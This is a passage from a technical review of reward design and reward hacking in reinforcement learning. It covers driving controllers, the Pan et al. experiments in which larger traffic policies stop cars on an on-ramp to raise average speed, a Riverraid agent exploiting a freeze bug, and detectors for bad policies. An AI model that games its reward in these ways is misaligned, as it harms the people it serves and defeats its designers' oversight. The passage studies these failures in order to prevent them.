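In the 10 km example, the break-even distance under such a schedule always equals the current penalty, so a policy that crashes every 500 km still gains by driving as long as the penalty is below 500. The designer can raise the penalty as fast as the distance between crashes grows. If the policy never reaches a million kilometres per crash, the full penalty makes it stay parked, as it should. The schedule gets harder to carry out near the end, when crashes are so rare that the learner almost never incurs the penalty and nobody can confirm the crash rate without an enormous test mileage. Knox and colleagues did not test the schedule, and they listed as future work a demonstration that agents can learn under properly strict rewards.

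Some designers avoid large penalties by ranking the objectives. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a learner that considered lane changes, safety, traffic rules and comfort in a fixed order of importance, so the designer didn't have to weigh them against each other. They also recommend rulebooks, already used in planning software for autonomous vehicles, which rank driving rules by priority and judge a trajectory by the rules it breaks. But if the top priority is to make a collision as unlikely as possible, staying parked beats every policy that carries any risk. The learner in the review avoided this sort of problem with a threshold for each objective, which somebody had to tune. To set the safety threshold, the designer still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, as with the indifference point.

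### Loopholes, omissions and double counting

The check for loopholes does need a trained policy. When the policy repeatedly behaves badly in the same way, the designer takes one of its runs and changes it as little as possible to remove that behaviour. If the original run has a higher return than the changed one, the reward probably has a loophole. In the driving papers, Knox and colleagues found nothing as blatant as the boat's circling, perhaps because the designers had noticed such failures during tuning and removed them. Subtle loopholes, like the one behind the racing car's tendency to stay in the middle of the track, are harder to see because the policy still drives fairly well.

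Leaving an outcome out of the reward function gives it a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues found that all 10 papers they studied closely left out at least one outcome they considered necessary, though they call this judgment highly subjective. A penalty on acceleration, for example, only partly accounts for fuel use and discomfort. In a later review, Abouelazm and colleagues list nine papers with no comfort term. They found no paper that adapted its reward function to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road.

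Adding a missing outcome is not always simple, even for progress, which seems the easiest to measure, as the share of the route that the car has covered. A taxi service that always stops halfway and one that cancels half its trips but completes the rest both average 50% progress. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second, and most commuters would surely agree, because half the distance is rarely worth half as much to a passenger as the full trip.

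Double counting distorts the weights in a less visible way. If a reward function penalises both collisions and repair bills, damage to the car counts twice and injury to a pedestrian only once. Deleting the collision penalty would leave out the injury, and deleting the repair bills would leave out ordinary wear. A better solution is to split the collision penalty into harm to people and animals, damage to other property, and damage to the car, and drop the last part because the repair bills already cover it.

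Finally, a reader cannot run most of these checks without a full description of the problem. Only one of the 10 papers gave its reward function, discount factor, time step length and rules for ending a run. The time step matters because a penalty of 0.1 per step for a waiting car adds up to 1 point per second if steps last 0.1 seconds, but 0.1 points per second if they last 1 second.

The break-even rate also depends on the time limit. In the crowd task, Knox and colleagues counted a parked car's losses up to the limit of 120 seconds. If the limit were 240 seconds, the parked car would lose twice as much and the break-even rate would fall from 1.02 km per crash to 0.42 km. An engineer could make that change to give slow agents more time, without realising that a car could then crash more than twice as often per kilometre and still score as well as a parked one.

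### Adjusting the reward until the policy looks right

Eight of the research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their reward functions, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched it drive, then changed the weights or terms and retrained until the agent drove acceptably.

Trial and error removes gross failures, but the reward function can overfit, meaning that it works with the learning algorithm, simulator and training time the designer used but not with others. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train for longer once they have settled on a final version. If so, the final policy optimises the reward harder than any policy the designer watched during tuning, which is when Goodhart's law causes problems. Trial and error also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the reward function suits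 whichever algorithm the designer used while adjusting it.

They approve of trial and error in two situations. A designer may freely adjust shaping rewards that are kept separate from the true reward, because shaping rewards are part of the learning method, not the task. A designer may also change the reward function after an agent's behavior reveals an outcome nobody had considered, but the change should reflect only what the designer has learned about the task.

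When Knox and colleagues wrote their survey, they knew of no research on the consequences of the practice. Booth, Knox and others later studied it in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023) and concluded that it leads to overfitting and to invalid descriptions of the task. One of their test problems was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it aims to spend as little time hungry as possible. Muslimani and colleagues report that experienced practitioners struggled to write good reward functions for it. One mistake is to give as much reward for not being thirsty as for not being hungry, because the agent can then stay by the water and go hungry.

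Muslimani and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that setting as few as four weights in a simple world of this kind was surprisingly difficult. A driving reward can easily have more than four terms, and each round of trial and error takes far longer.

### Scoring a reward function against people's rankings

The parked-car comparison tests a single pair of trips. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient extends it to as many pairs as a person is willing to rank, and like the parked-car check it requires no training. The formula given earlier assumed that there were no ties. The full version is

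$$\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ and $Q$ are still the numbers of pairs in the same and the opposite order, $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking.

The earlier example with four driving outcomes shows how the coefficient relates to indifference points. The reward function reversed one pair out of six and scored 0.67. A safe drive returned 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50, and the disputed policy crashed on one trip in ten. If the designer lowers the return of a crash to −90, the disputed policy has an expected return of 0 and ties with the parked car, and the coefficient rises to $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or 0.91. At −91 the order is right and the coefficient reaches 1. But the coefficient covers only the four outcomes that the person ranked. A car that crashes on one trip in a hundred would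 then have an expected return of about 9, far above the parked car, though most people would refuse to ride in it.

The choice of trajectories therefore matters a great deal. Muslimani and colleagues recommend runs that differ clearly in behaviour, and generated theirs with agents partly trained on various reward functions. In Hungry-Thirsty, scores from 12 well-chosen runs closely tracked scores from 1,200. In driving, the runs that matter most are rare, so a designer would have to include crashes deliberately, along with policies that crash at several rates.

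They also proved that the coefficient is unaffected by differences that do not matter. In tasks that run indefinitely, it stays the same when the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number or adds rewards based on a potential. The result for potentials holds only if the runs in each pair begin from the same distribution of starting states. If two trips start from different places, adding a potential can change their order, because the potentials of the starting states no longer cancel.

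In a test of whether the coefficient helps people, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of ready-made reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. They saw a ranking of 12 runs, supposedly made by an expert. With only the reward functions and the ranking, they picked the function that trained better agents 65% of the time, and more than half of the participants did no better than chance. They were right 93% of the time when they also had the coefficient, and 95% when a chart of the two rankings was added. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of mental workload fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient but no chart.

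These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own performance measure, which the researchers also used to decide which choice was right, so the coefficient was based on the same standard used to judge it. A human expert's ranking would contain mistakes, and collecting it would take time that the study did not count. The later lunar lander study was a harder test because participants had to set the weights themselves and a person had ranked the clips.

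### Searching for the revealing scenario

Abouelazm and colleagues looked for a general framework for validating driving rewards and found only the eight checks. They consider some of these impractical to do by hand. In particular, nobody can check every situation a car may meet to see whether the reward function encourages undesired behaviour. This criticism is fair for the loophole check but applies less to the parked-car comparison and the indifference point, which take a few minutes and revealed serious faults in every reward function that Knox and colleagues could score.

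As a first step towards automation, the review suggests scenario generators, programs that create or modify traffic situations to provoke accidents. A generator can produce far more situations than a person would think of, but a crash in one of them does not show that the reward is wrong, because the policy may not have learned enough. The designer still has to compare returns, as in the grid with pits.

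The scenarios that look most dangerous may not be the most informative about the reward, either. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tested a method that chooses environments to help a designer improve a reward function. In simulated driving, with a simulated designer and a known true reward, the method led to better reward functions than choosing environments at random or by a rule of thumb for difficulty. In one useful scene, the autonomous car crashed on a fairly empty road with just two human-driven vehicles. Someone assembling a set of hard cases would probably have left that scene out. A real designer would be less consistent than the simulated one, so these results show only that the search can work under good conditions.

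### Learning the weights from rankings

Since adjusting weights by hand is slow and unreliable, researchers have also tried to learn them from people's rankings. Muslimani and colleagues turned the alignment coefficient into something that a learning algorithm can maximise directly. The coefficient itself is unsuitable because it jumps whenever a pair changes order. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces each count with a smooth curve:

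$$\text{average of } \; y \tanh\left(\alpha\,[G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)]\right)$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the person preferred trajectory $\tau_1$ and −1 if they preferred $\tau_2$, and $\alpha$ controls how sharp the curve is. The value for each pair lies between −1 and 1, so a few pairs that the reward function gets badly wrong, perhaps because the person made a mistake, cannot dominate the result. The usual method minimises cross-entropy, which has no such limit.

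In the lunar lander game, agents trained on rewards learned with Soft-TAC landed on the pad in 70% of runs, compared with 50% for rewards learned with cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance. Agents trained on the game's standard reward landed in 100% of runs. With a simulated hopping robot, agents trained on the learned rewards scored less than half as much as agents trained on the true reward. Learning the weights saves labour, but on this evidence it doesn't yet match a good handwritten reward where one exists.

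The same paper gives an unusually open account of a company's driving rewards, although the cars are virtual. Sony AI trains agents for the racing game *Gran Turismo 7* with a reward that is a weighted sum of terms. The default weights are 1 for progress along the track and 0.5 each for overtaking and collisions. Soft-TAC learned a progress weight of 7 from pairs of laps labelled by speed alone. The resulting agents averaged 271 seconds for their best lap, compared with 276 seconds under the default.

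The researchers then ranked races from aggressive to timid and learned a reward function for each style. The aggressive reward had a collision weight close to zero and an overtaking weight of 2.7. Its agents hit other cars and left the track more often than agents trained on the default reward, without finishing significantly higher. The timid reward had a collision weight of 2.4 and no reward for overtaking, and its agents drove more carefully and finished further back. The method reproduced the preferences of whoever ranked the races, including a tolerance for collisions, so choosing the rankers is a safety decision when the controller will drive on public roads.

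California requires companies testing autonomous vehicles on real roads to report every collision and how far they drive per disengagement, which is any occasion when the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. Knox and colleagues point out that miles per disengagement and miles per collision each cover only distance and a count of one kind of event, and that the two measures can move in opposite directions. A cautious safety driver who takes over early reduces the miles per disengagement but may increase the miles per collision. These public figures describe how a vehicle performed, but an outsider cannot work out from them what reward, if any, its software learned from.

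A more recent method collects preferences before any car has driven. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, had two language models discuss a task and write a short list of measurable terms for the reward. Their program then generated pairs of hypothetical outcomes, such as a high average speed with small gaps between vehicles and a lower speed with larger gaps, and learned the terms' weights from preferences between them. In some tests the preferences came from a known true reward, and in others from a language model that had read a written description of the objective. No people ranked the outcomes, and the paper leaves open whether they could make sensible judgments about outcomes that may be physically impossible.

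The results were scored with the alignment coefficient, using 500 simulated runs per task. One task was to control a fleet of autonomous vehicles on a highway. When the only objective was a high average speed for all traffic, a written description was enough to produce reward functions that scored between 0.94 and 1.00, whether a language model wrote them directly or the new method learned them from the model's preferences. When the objective also included safe distances between vehicles, no reward function based on a written description scored above 0.27, even when the description came from a model that had seen the code of the true reward.

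## Highway merging with average speed in place of journey time

A designer who wants a controller to reduce traffic jams might reward it for the average speed of all the cars on the road. Drivers care more about how long their journeys take, but speed can be measured at every step, and in ordinary traffic higher speeds mean shorter journeys. Pan and colleagues tried this substitution in a simulated highway with an on-ramp, and their more capable controllers learned to stop cars from joining the highway.

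### How the controller came to block the ramp

Most cars in the simulation follow a standard model of human driving. They go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. A learned policy sets the acceleration of a few automated cars, based on the position and speed of each one and its immediate neighbours. The true reward is higher for shorter journeys and gentler acceleration. The proxy reward uses average speed in place of journey time.

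Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the cars on the highway slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped the automated car on the ramp. The highway cars, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to make room, so average speed went up. The average journey time also went up, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 20 m/s and the average is 20. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 25 m/s, and the average is 20 × 25 / 21 = 23.8. Now suppose every car has 1 km to go:

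| What the ramp car does | Average speed | Average journey time |
|---|---|---|
| Merges at once | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| Waits, and takes 250 s in all | 23.8 m/s while it waits | 50 s |
| Waits, and takes 600 s in all | 23.8 m/s while it waits | 67 s |
| Never leaves | 23.8 m/s | grows without limit |

A stationary car can lower the average speed by at most 1/21, however long it stands there, but its journey time grows with every second. A short wait may be worthwhile. If the ramp car gets through in under 250 seconds and its eventual merge delays nobody, the average journey is shorter than if it had merged at once. But when the reward is average speed, the controller never has a reason to end the wait. Neither measure settles whether it is fair for 20 people to save 10 seconds each while one person loses more than three minutes.

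The fault also depends on how busy the road is. With the same speeds and three cars on the highway, blocking the ramp gives an average of 18.75 m/s, so merging scores higher. With four cars the two tie, and with five or more blocking scores higher. On a real road with light traffic, a merging car would slow the others less, so it would take more cars for blocking to score higher. Even so, a designer who tested the reward only in light traffic could conclude that it ranked the two behaviours correctly.

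A designer could have found this fault without training a controller, using the same sort of calculation that compares a crash with a parked car. But the designer would have had to consider a car that never merges, and human drivers almost never behave that way.

### Wrong weights, the wrong concept, too narrow a scope

Pan and colleagues distinguish three kinds of misspecification and illustrate each with traffic.

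- **Wrong weights.** The proxy has the right terms in the wrong proportions. If a city wants short journeys and low emissions, and penalises acceleration too lightly, it gets more emissions than it wanted.
- **The wrong concept.** The proxy measures a different quantity that is supposed to capture the same idea, such as average speed for congestion.
- **Too narrow a scope.** The proxy measures the right quantity in only some places or at some times. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

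In the example above, sensors that covered only the highway would leave the stranded car out of the average. Blocking the ramp would then score 25 m/s instead of 23.8.

They built nine proxies of these kinds in four simulators. The simulators covered traffic; a pandemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas, where the policy tightens or loosens social distancing each day; Riverraid, an Atari game about flying a plane over a river; and blood glucose in type 1 diabetes. They trained policies of different sizes on each proxy and checked whether the true reward fell as the networks grew.

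| Simulator | Proxy | Kind of mistake | True reward fell? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | weights | no | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | weights | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed replaces journey time | concept | yes | yes |
| Traffic | counts speed only near the merge | scope | yes | yes |
| Pandemic | gives health too little weight | weights | no | no |
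| Pandemic | ignores political cost | concept | yes | yes |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | weights | no | no |
| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | concept | no | no |
| Blood glucose | health risk replaces treatment cost | concept | yes | no |

Wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases, and wrong concepts in three of four. Engineers can't use these proportions to estimate how often a real reward will fail, because the researchers chose the proxies. The distinction is still useful because each fault needs a different repair. If only the weights are wrong, a designer can adjust them or learn them from people's rankings, as in the driving studies. A wrong concept needs a new term, since changing the weight on average speed can't turn it into journey time. A scope that is too narrow usually needs more sensors.

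The pandemic case is less clearly a failure than the merge. The larger policy tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because restrictions imposed before the public sees any sign of infection may cause unrest. Many public health officials would presumably prefer the larger policy. The researchers choose the true reward in these experiments, and a reader could reasonably disagree with their choice here.

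In Riverraid, the proxy that discouraged shooting was harmless. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points by passing checkpoints, so the game score also rose. However, some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the clock kept running, which earned them a high reward for surviving without shooting.

### Sudden changes with capability

Network sizes in these experiments varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. In four of the five harmful cases, once the network passed a certain size, the proxy reward rose sharply, the true reward dropped sharply and the policy behaved in a visibly different way. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

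In the merging case, the change from merging to stopping is probably abrupt partly because intermediate behavior scores badly. A car that creeps onto the highway at 10 m/s holds up everyone behind it, so it scores lower than either a smooth merge or a full stop, even on the proxy. A policy is therefore likely to do one or the other, with little intermediate behavior to warn engineers of the change. An engineer who plotted the true reward for several small networks and extrapolated would have expected larger networks to merge well too.

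A controller can also become more capable without a larger network. Pan and colleagues varied how finely the traffic policy could set its acceleration, and finer control left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, more random testing for infection gave the policy better information, and the true reward fell slightly. In Riverraid, with a proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had done no harm with that proxy. So a "no" in the table does not mean that a proxy is safe under every kind of improvement. A plant operator who installs a better sensor or a more precise actuator and retrains the controller has reason to test the controller's behaviour again, even if the reward function hasn't changed.

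### Detecting a policy that has gone wrong

In traffic or public health, the true reward may become known only occasionally, or never. Pan and colleagues therefore asked whether a program could detect a bad policy without knowing the true reward. The program gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, and an unknown one. It runs the unknown policy in simulation, measures how much its choices of action differ from the trusted policy's, and flags it if the difference is large.

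They tested three versions of the detector on 74 traffic and pandemic policies that one of the researchers had labelled acceptable or problematic. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so random guessing would score 50%. On the policies trained to maximise average speed at the merge, the three detectors scored 53%, 55% and 71%. The highest score on any test was 89%, on a highway bottleneck with wrong weights, but that test had only nine problematic policies and three acceptable ones. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tests.

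Pan and colleagues presented these detectors as a baseline for others to beat. A basic difficulty is that a policy that improves on the trusted one also behaves differently from it, and the size of the difference does not show whether the change is for the better. The researchers also left out every policy they found ambiguous when labelling, which made the task easier than a real one. If a designer used such a detector in training to steer the learner away from bad policies, the learner would be optimising against it and might find behaviour that it misses.

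### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking makes the intended objective worse, but the definition used so far does not specify the baseline for comparison or whether every reward function can count as a proxy. If a designer accidentally reversed the sign of the true reward, optimising the reversed reward would make things worse, but few people would say that the learner had exploited a loophole.

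Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, answer both questions with a reference policy, which they call the base policy. It represents the behaviour the designer had in mind when writing the reward, such as ordinary human driving. A reward function $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy:

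$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

Here $J(\pi, R)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ under the reward $R$, averaged per step. A reward with the wrong sign fails the correlation test, so it isn't a proxy. A mediocre policy is not hacking either, as long as it is no worse than the base policy.

The merging case fits this definition well. Laidlaw and colleagues ran the same traffic simulator with a model of human driving as the base policy and total journey time as the true reward. They found that average speed clearly correlated with short journeys. When they optimised average speed, the automated cars blocked the on-ramp and the true reward fell far below that of human driving.

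Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation between average speed and the true reward in the merging case, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive one. Pan and colleagues used 30 runs of their own learned policies, and merging was the only one of their cases where the correlation was negative. They compared whole runs, while Laidlaw and colleagues correlated rewards at single moments. The two groups also used different policies, which matters more to a designer. A proxy that looks sound on records of human traffic can look unsound on a learner's behaviour, so it makes sense to check the correlation on both.

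Skalse and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in 2022. They called a proxy unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, only a rescaled version of the true reward meets this standard. The geometry from the first section suggests why. If the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some small change of policy will usually raise one return and lower the other. The strict standard gives a guarantee that holds for every policy, but it rules out practically every reward function an engineer could write. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition admits ordinary proxies and considers only whether optimising them does worse than current practice. The verdict therefore depends on the base policy, and a fairly bad controller would pass if it were compared with a fleet of reckless drivers.

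### Limiting the states a policy visits

The definition suggests a remedy. Average speed is a good proxy where human drivers go and a bad one where they don't, such as standing indefinitely on a ramp. A designer can therefore subtract a penalty for visiting states and actions that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the result. If $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, then

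$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies have moved from the base policy's. For each state and action, the new frequency is squared and then divided by the old one. $\chi^2$ is the sum of these values, with 1 subtracted from the total.

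Suppose human drivers are at a standstill on the ramp 0.1% of the time, and the correlation is 0.8. A policy that stands there 0.2% of the time, and otherwise drives like a person, has

$$\chi^2 = \frac{0.002^2}{0.001} + \frac{0.998^2}{0.999} - 1 \approx 0.001$$

and the square root in the bound is about 0.02. Almost any gain in average speed then guarantees shorter journeys. A policy that stands there half the time has a $\chi^2$ of about 249, so it would need a proxy gain of 9.5 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed anything. The bound doesn't prove that such a policy is bad, only that its high proxy reward is no evidence that it is good.

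Chatbot developers already use a similar penalty when they train on human preferences, but it limits changes in actions. It compares what the new and old policies would do in the same situation and does not account for which situations the new policy gets into. This makes no difference for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but it matters for a car because small changes in action add up. A car that enters a ramp at 20 m/s and brakes gently at 0.5 m/s² stops after 40 seconds and 400 metres. It acts much like a cautious driver at every moment, yet it ends up in a state that drivers rarely reach. A limit on the states visited penalises the standstill directly. Laidlaw and colleagues also proved that almost no limit on actions alone can give a guarantee like the one above.

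Their experiments compared limits on actions with limits on the combination of states and actions. They also used a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy gives extra reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. Higher numbers are better, and all of them are true reward:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | 5.86 |
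| Proxy, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, best limit on actions | −1.29 | −12.20 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, best limit on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | 8.54 |

In traffic, limiting actions alone and limiting both states and actions each prevented the disaster and beat human driving, with a modest difference between the two. Limiting actions alone gained almost nothing over the base policy in the pandemic simulator or in blood glucose control. Limiting both helped in every case, although in the pandemic simulator it recovered only about a tenth of what training on the true reward achieved. The pandemic proxy ignores political cost, and staying near the base policy can't supply that missing information.

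The results probably overstate how well the method would work in the field. Each figure is the median of five training runs at the best penalty strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward, and a designer in the field would not have that. The theory does give a recommended strength based on the correlation $\rho$, which a designer could estimate for traffic from recorded journeys, because human drivers supply plenty of data about the base policy. The states-and-actions penalty is also harder to compute. Nobody can write down how often a policy visits each state of a highway, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' states apart and computed the penalty from its output.

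### How much a reward function would have to specify

Limits like these hold a controller back, but in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues argue that a better reward function would not make them unnecessary for a sufficiently capable agent, because a safe reward function would have to contain an impractical amount of information. Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits, which is the product of two factors. The first depends on how rare good outcomes are, and the second is one divided by the chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome if it tried. The second factor reflects the need for contingency plans, since a reward function that identifies only one good outcome is useless if the agent can't reach it. The function therefore has to rank a great many outcomes.

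The bound depends heavily on the values assumed. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, anything below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and an agent pursuing an unrelated objective would average about 0.01, including the margin that the theorem adds for variation. The first factor is then 2.3 bits. If the agent can reach any given outcome one time in a million, the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. The paper gets prohibitive figures by considering a software agent whose outcomes are whole histories of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one such history might take terabytes, and the reward function might need to cover millions or billions of them.

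The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. This is false in traffic, because anyone who prefers a 50-second journey to a 60-second one will also prefer it to a 70-second one. A second theorem relaxes the assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value into clusters, but it still assumes that knowing the value of one cluster doesn't help predict the value of another. Besides the fixed objective and fully informed agent described earlier, both theorems assume that the reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them, and that the agent fully maximises the proxy. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing the fixed objective in practice by letting the agent keep learning what people want while it operates.

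A third theorem, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' law, is closer to Laidlaw and colleagues' result. It shows that however little information the designer can supply, some proxy combined with a tight enough limit on optimisation does better than a policy chosen in ignorance. The theorem proves only that such a proxy and limit exist, so a traffic engineer would still have to find them by experiment.

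### The controllers for Interstate 24

Researchers have run learned traffic controllers on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These jams form in dense traffic when one driver brakes and each driver behind reacts. They travel backwards through the traffic and waste fuel because drivers keep braking and accelerating. An automated car can absorb a wave by leaving a larger gap and driving at a steadier speed.

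Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward for one such controller:

$$r_t = -0.06\,\bar E_t - 0.02\,a_t^2 - 0.6\,[\text{gap outside limits}] - 0.005\,\frac{h_t}{v_t}\,[h_t > 10 \text{ and } v_t > 1]$$

$\bar E_t$ is the average rate of fuel use across the automated car and the 24 simulated human-driven cars behind it. For the automated car, $a_t$ is the acceleration, $h_t$ is the gap to the car in front in metres, and $v_t$ is the speed in metres per second. Each term in square brackets equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise.

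The first two terms have the same loophole as the on-ramp. Lichtlé and colleagues point out that a car can satisfy them by stopping. The terms measure fuel per second, but people want to use less fuel per kilometre. Suppose a car burns 1.5 ml per second at 25 m/s and 0.3 ml per second while idling. Driving uses 60 ml per kilometre, while idling uses fuel without covering any distance. Measured per second, however, idling uses only a fifth as much fuel. The designers used a per-step measure to avoid rewarding the learner only at the end.

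They closed the loophole with the two terms about the gap and with rules that override the policy. If the gap exceeds 120 metres or the distance driven in six seconds, whichever is longer, the car accelerates regardless of what the policy has chosen. If a slightly pessimistic estimate shows the car reaching the one in front within six seconds, it brakes as hard as the controller allows.

The override prevents a permanent standstill while traffic ahead is moving, even if the designers misjudged the weights. The last term is zero when the car is moving at 1 m/s or less, so a stationary car receives no penalty for its gap until the car in front is 120 metres away. After that, the penalty is 0.6 per step, over three times the penalty for the hardest braking, and the override makes the car move regardless of the penalties.

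The reward also has no term for throughput, the number of cars that pass a point in a given time, and it covers only cars in one lane. Lichtlé and colleagues found that allowing larger gaps saved more fuel but usually reduced throughput. A penalty for straying from human behaviour, like Laidlaw and colleagues', might not suit this task, because the controller absorbs waves by leaving large gaps, which human drivers rarely do in dense traffic.

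The researchers trained the controller on four recordings of real highway drives and tested it on six others, with 200 simulated vehicles in each test. When one car in 25 was automated, average miles per gallon rose by 4% to 20% compared with all-human traffic. When the simulation included lane changing, the gain was 6% to 15%. The smallest gain came on a recording of mostly free-flowing traffic, which has few waves to smooth, and the largest came on a recording with many waves. On the recording with many waves, throughput fell by 5% when lane changing was included. A 15.4% rise in miles per gallon means about 13% less fuel for the same distance, which is less than the "over 15%" reduction in energy consumption that the paper reports.

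*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two-layer system used in the November 2022 road test with 100 cars. A central planner combined live traffic data, which lagged by about three minutes, with reports from the cars and sent each car a target speed. A controller in each car decided how to follow it. The Toyotas in the fleet accepted acceleration commands. In the Nissans and Cadillacs, the controller could only change the settings of the factory cruise control, which still kept its own distance from the car ahead.

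According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the team trained more than 150 drivers and ran the cars during the morning rush hour for five days, on two fixed routes around a stretch of road lined with cameras. It was important to concentrate the cars, because for 100 cars to make up 4% of traffic, as in the simulations, there can be no more than 2,500 vehicles in total.

During the road test, each automated car reported its speed and position every second, and roadside cameras recorded the paths of all vehicles, including those with human drivers. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025), which covers a separate learned system for setting speed limits on the same highway, reports that the network had 276 cameras over 4.2 miles. Researchers can use these records to work out speeds, gaps and the time each vehicle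 takes to cross the stretch. The records don't include fuel use, so researchers have to estimate any saving for the surrounding traffic with a model that converts speed and acceleration into fuel consumption. The model in Lichtlé and colleagues' reward came from a single type of car and assumed a flat road. If researchers also used it to judge the road test, any error in the model that the controller had learned to exploit would appear in the results as a saving.

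Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, discuss smoother traffic flow from the learned controllers both in simulation and on the road. An effect in the road test is hard to attribute to one reward function, though, because the fleet could run controllers based on either reinforcement learning or conventional mathematics. Lee and colleagues write that they could choose the next test's controller using data less than 24 hours old, because nobody fully knew how the highway would respond until there were enough cars on it to have an effect. The camera records also cover only the road in view, so a controller that smoothed traffic there by delaying drivers upstream would look better in these records than it was.

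## Insulin and sepsis treatment, where outcomes are delayed and disputed

Patients and doctors may wait days or years to learn what a treatment did, and they can disagree about which of its effects matter most. A reinforcement learner still needs a numerical reward to maximise. For insulin dosing, researchers compute the reward from each glucose reading and train controllers in a simulator. For sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, they have mostly used hospital records, and the best-known reward depends only on whether the patient survived.

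### The simulated insulin controller

People with type 1 diabetes cannot produce insulin, the hormone that controls blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves their glucose high, which damages their health over the long term, but an overdose can quickly push it low enough to cause a coma or death. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020), Fox, Lee and colleagues trained controllers to choose the doses without human input.

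Their simulator has 30 virtual patients: ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. The patients eat meals of varying size at varying times, and the controller gets no information about the meals. Every five minutes, it receives the last four hours of sensor readings and insulin doses, 48 of each, and picks the next dose. It can add insulin but can't remove it. The largest dose is about what the patient would normally need for a meal. Half of the network's output range means "no insulin", which makes it easy for the controller to learn to give none.

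The reward is minus a risk score, which depends on the glucose reading $g$ in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL):

$$\text{risk}(g) = 10\left[3.5506\left((\ln g)^{0.8353} - 3.7932\right)\right]^2$$

*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) gives this form. Fox and colleagues print one bracket and one constant differently, but only this form produces their reported risk of 25 at both 70 and 280 mg/dL.

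| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk |
|---|---|
| 50 (low) | 56.3 |
| 70 | 25.0 |
| 100 (normal) | 5.7 |
| 139 | 0.0 |
| 250 (high) | 17.6 |
| 400 (very high) | 56.3 |

A fall of 50 from the normal reading adds about 51 points of risk, while a rise of 150 adds only 12. A reading of 50 is as bad as one of 400. The risk function reaches zero near 139, so a reading of 100 scores slightly worse than one of 180 (a risk of 3.5). This ranking would be odd for a healthy person, but it gives some margin to a controller with a noisy sensor and no warning of meals. Fox and colleagues also tried rewarding time within a target range and closeness to a target value. The risk function worked best and led to less time with low glucose.

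The risk function also applies an immediate penalty for harm that would appear much later. The discount factor is 0.99 per five-minute step, so a reward one day ahead has 5.5% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward a week ahead has almost none. If the designers penalised complications that take years to develop only when they appeared, the penalties would have no practical effect on what the controller learned.

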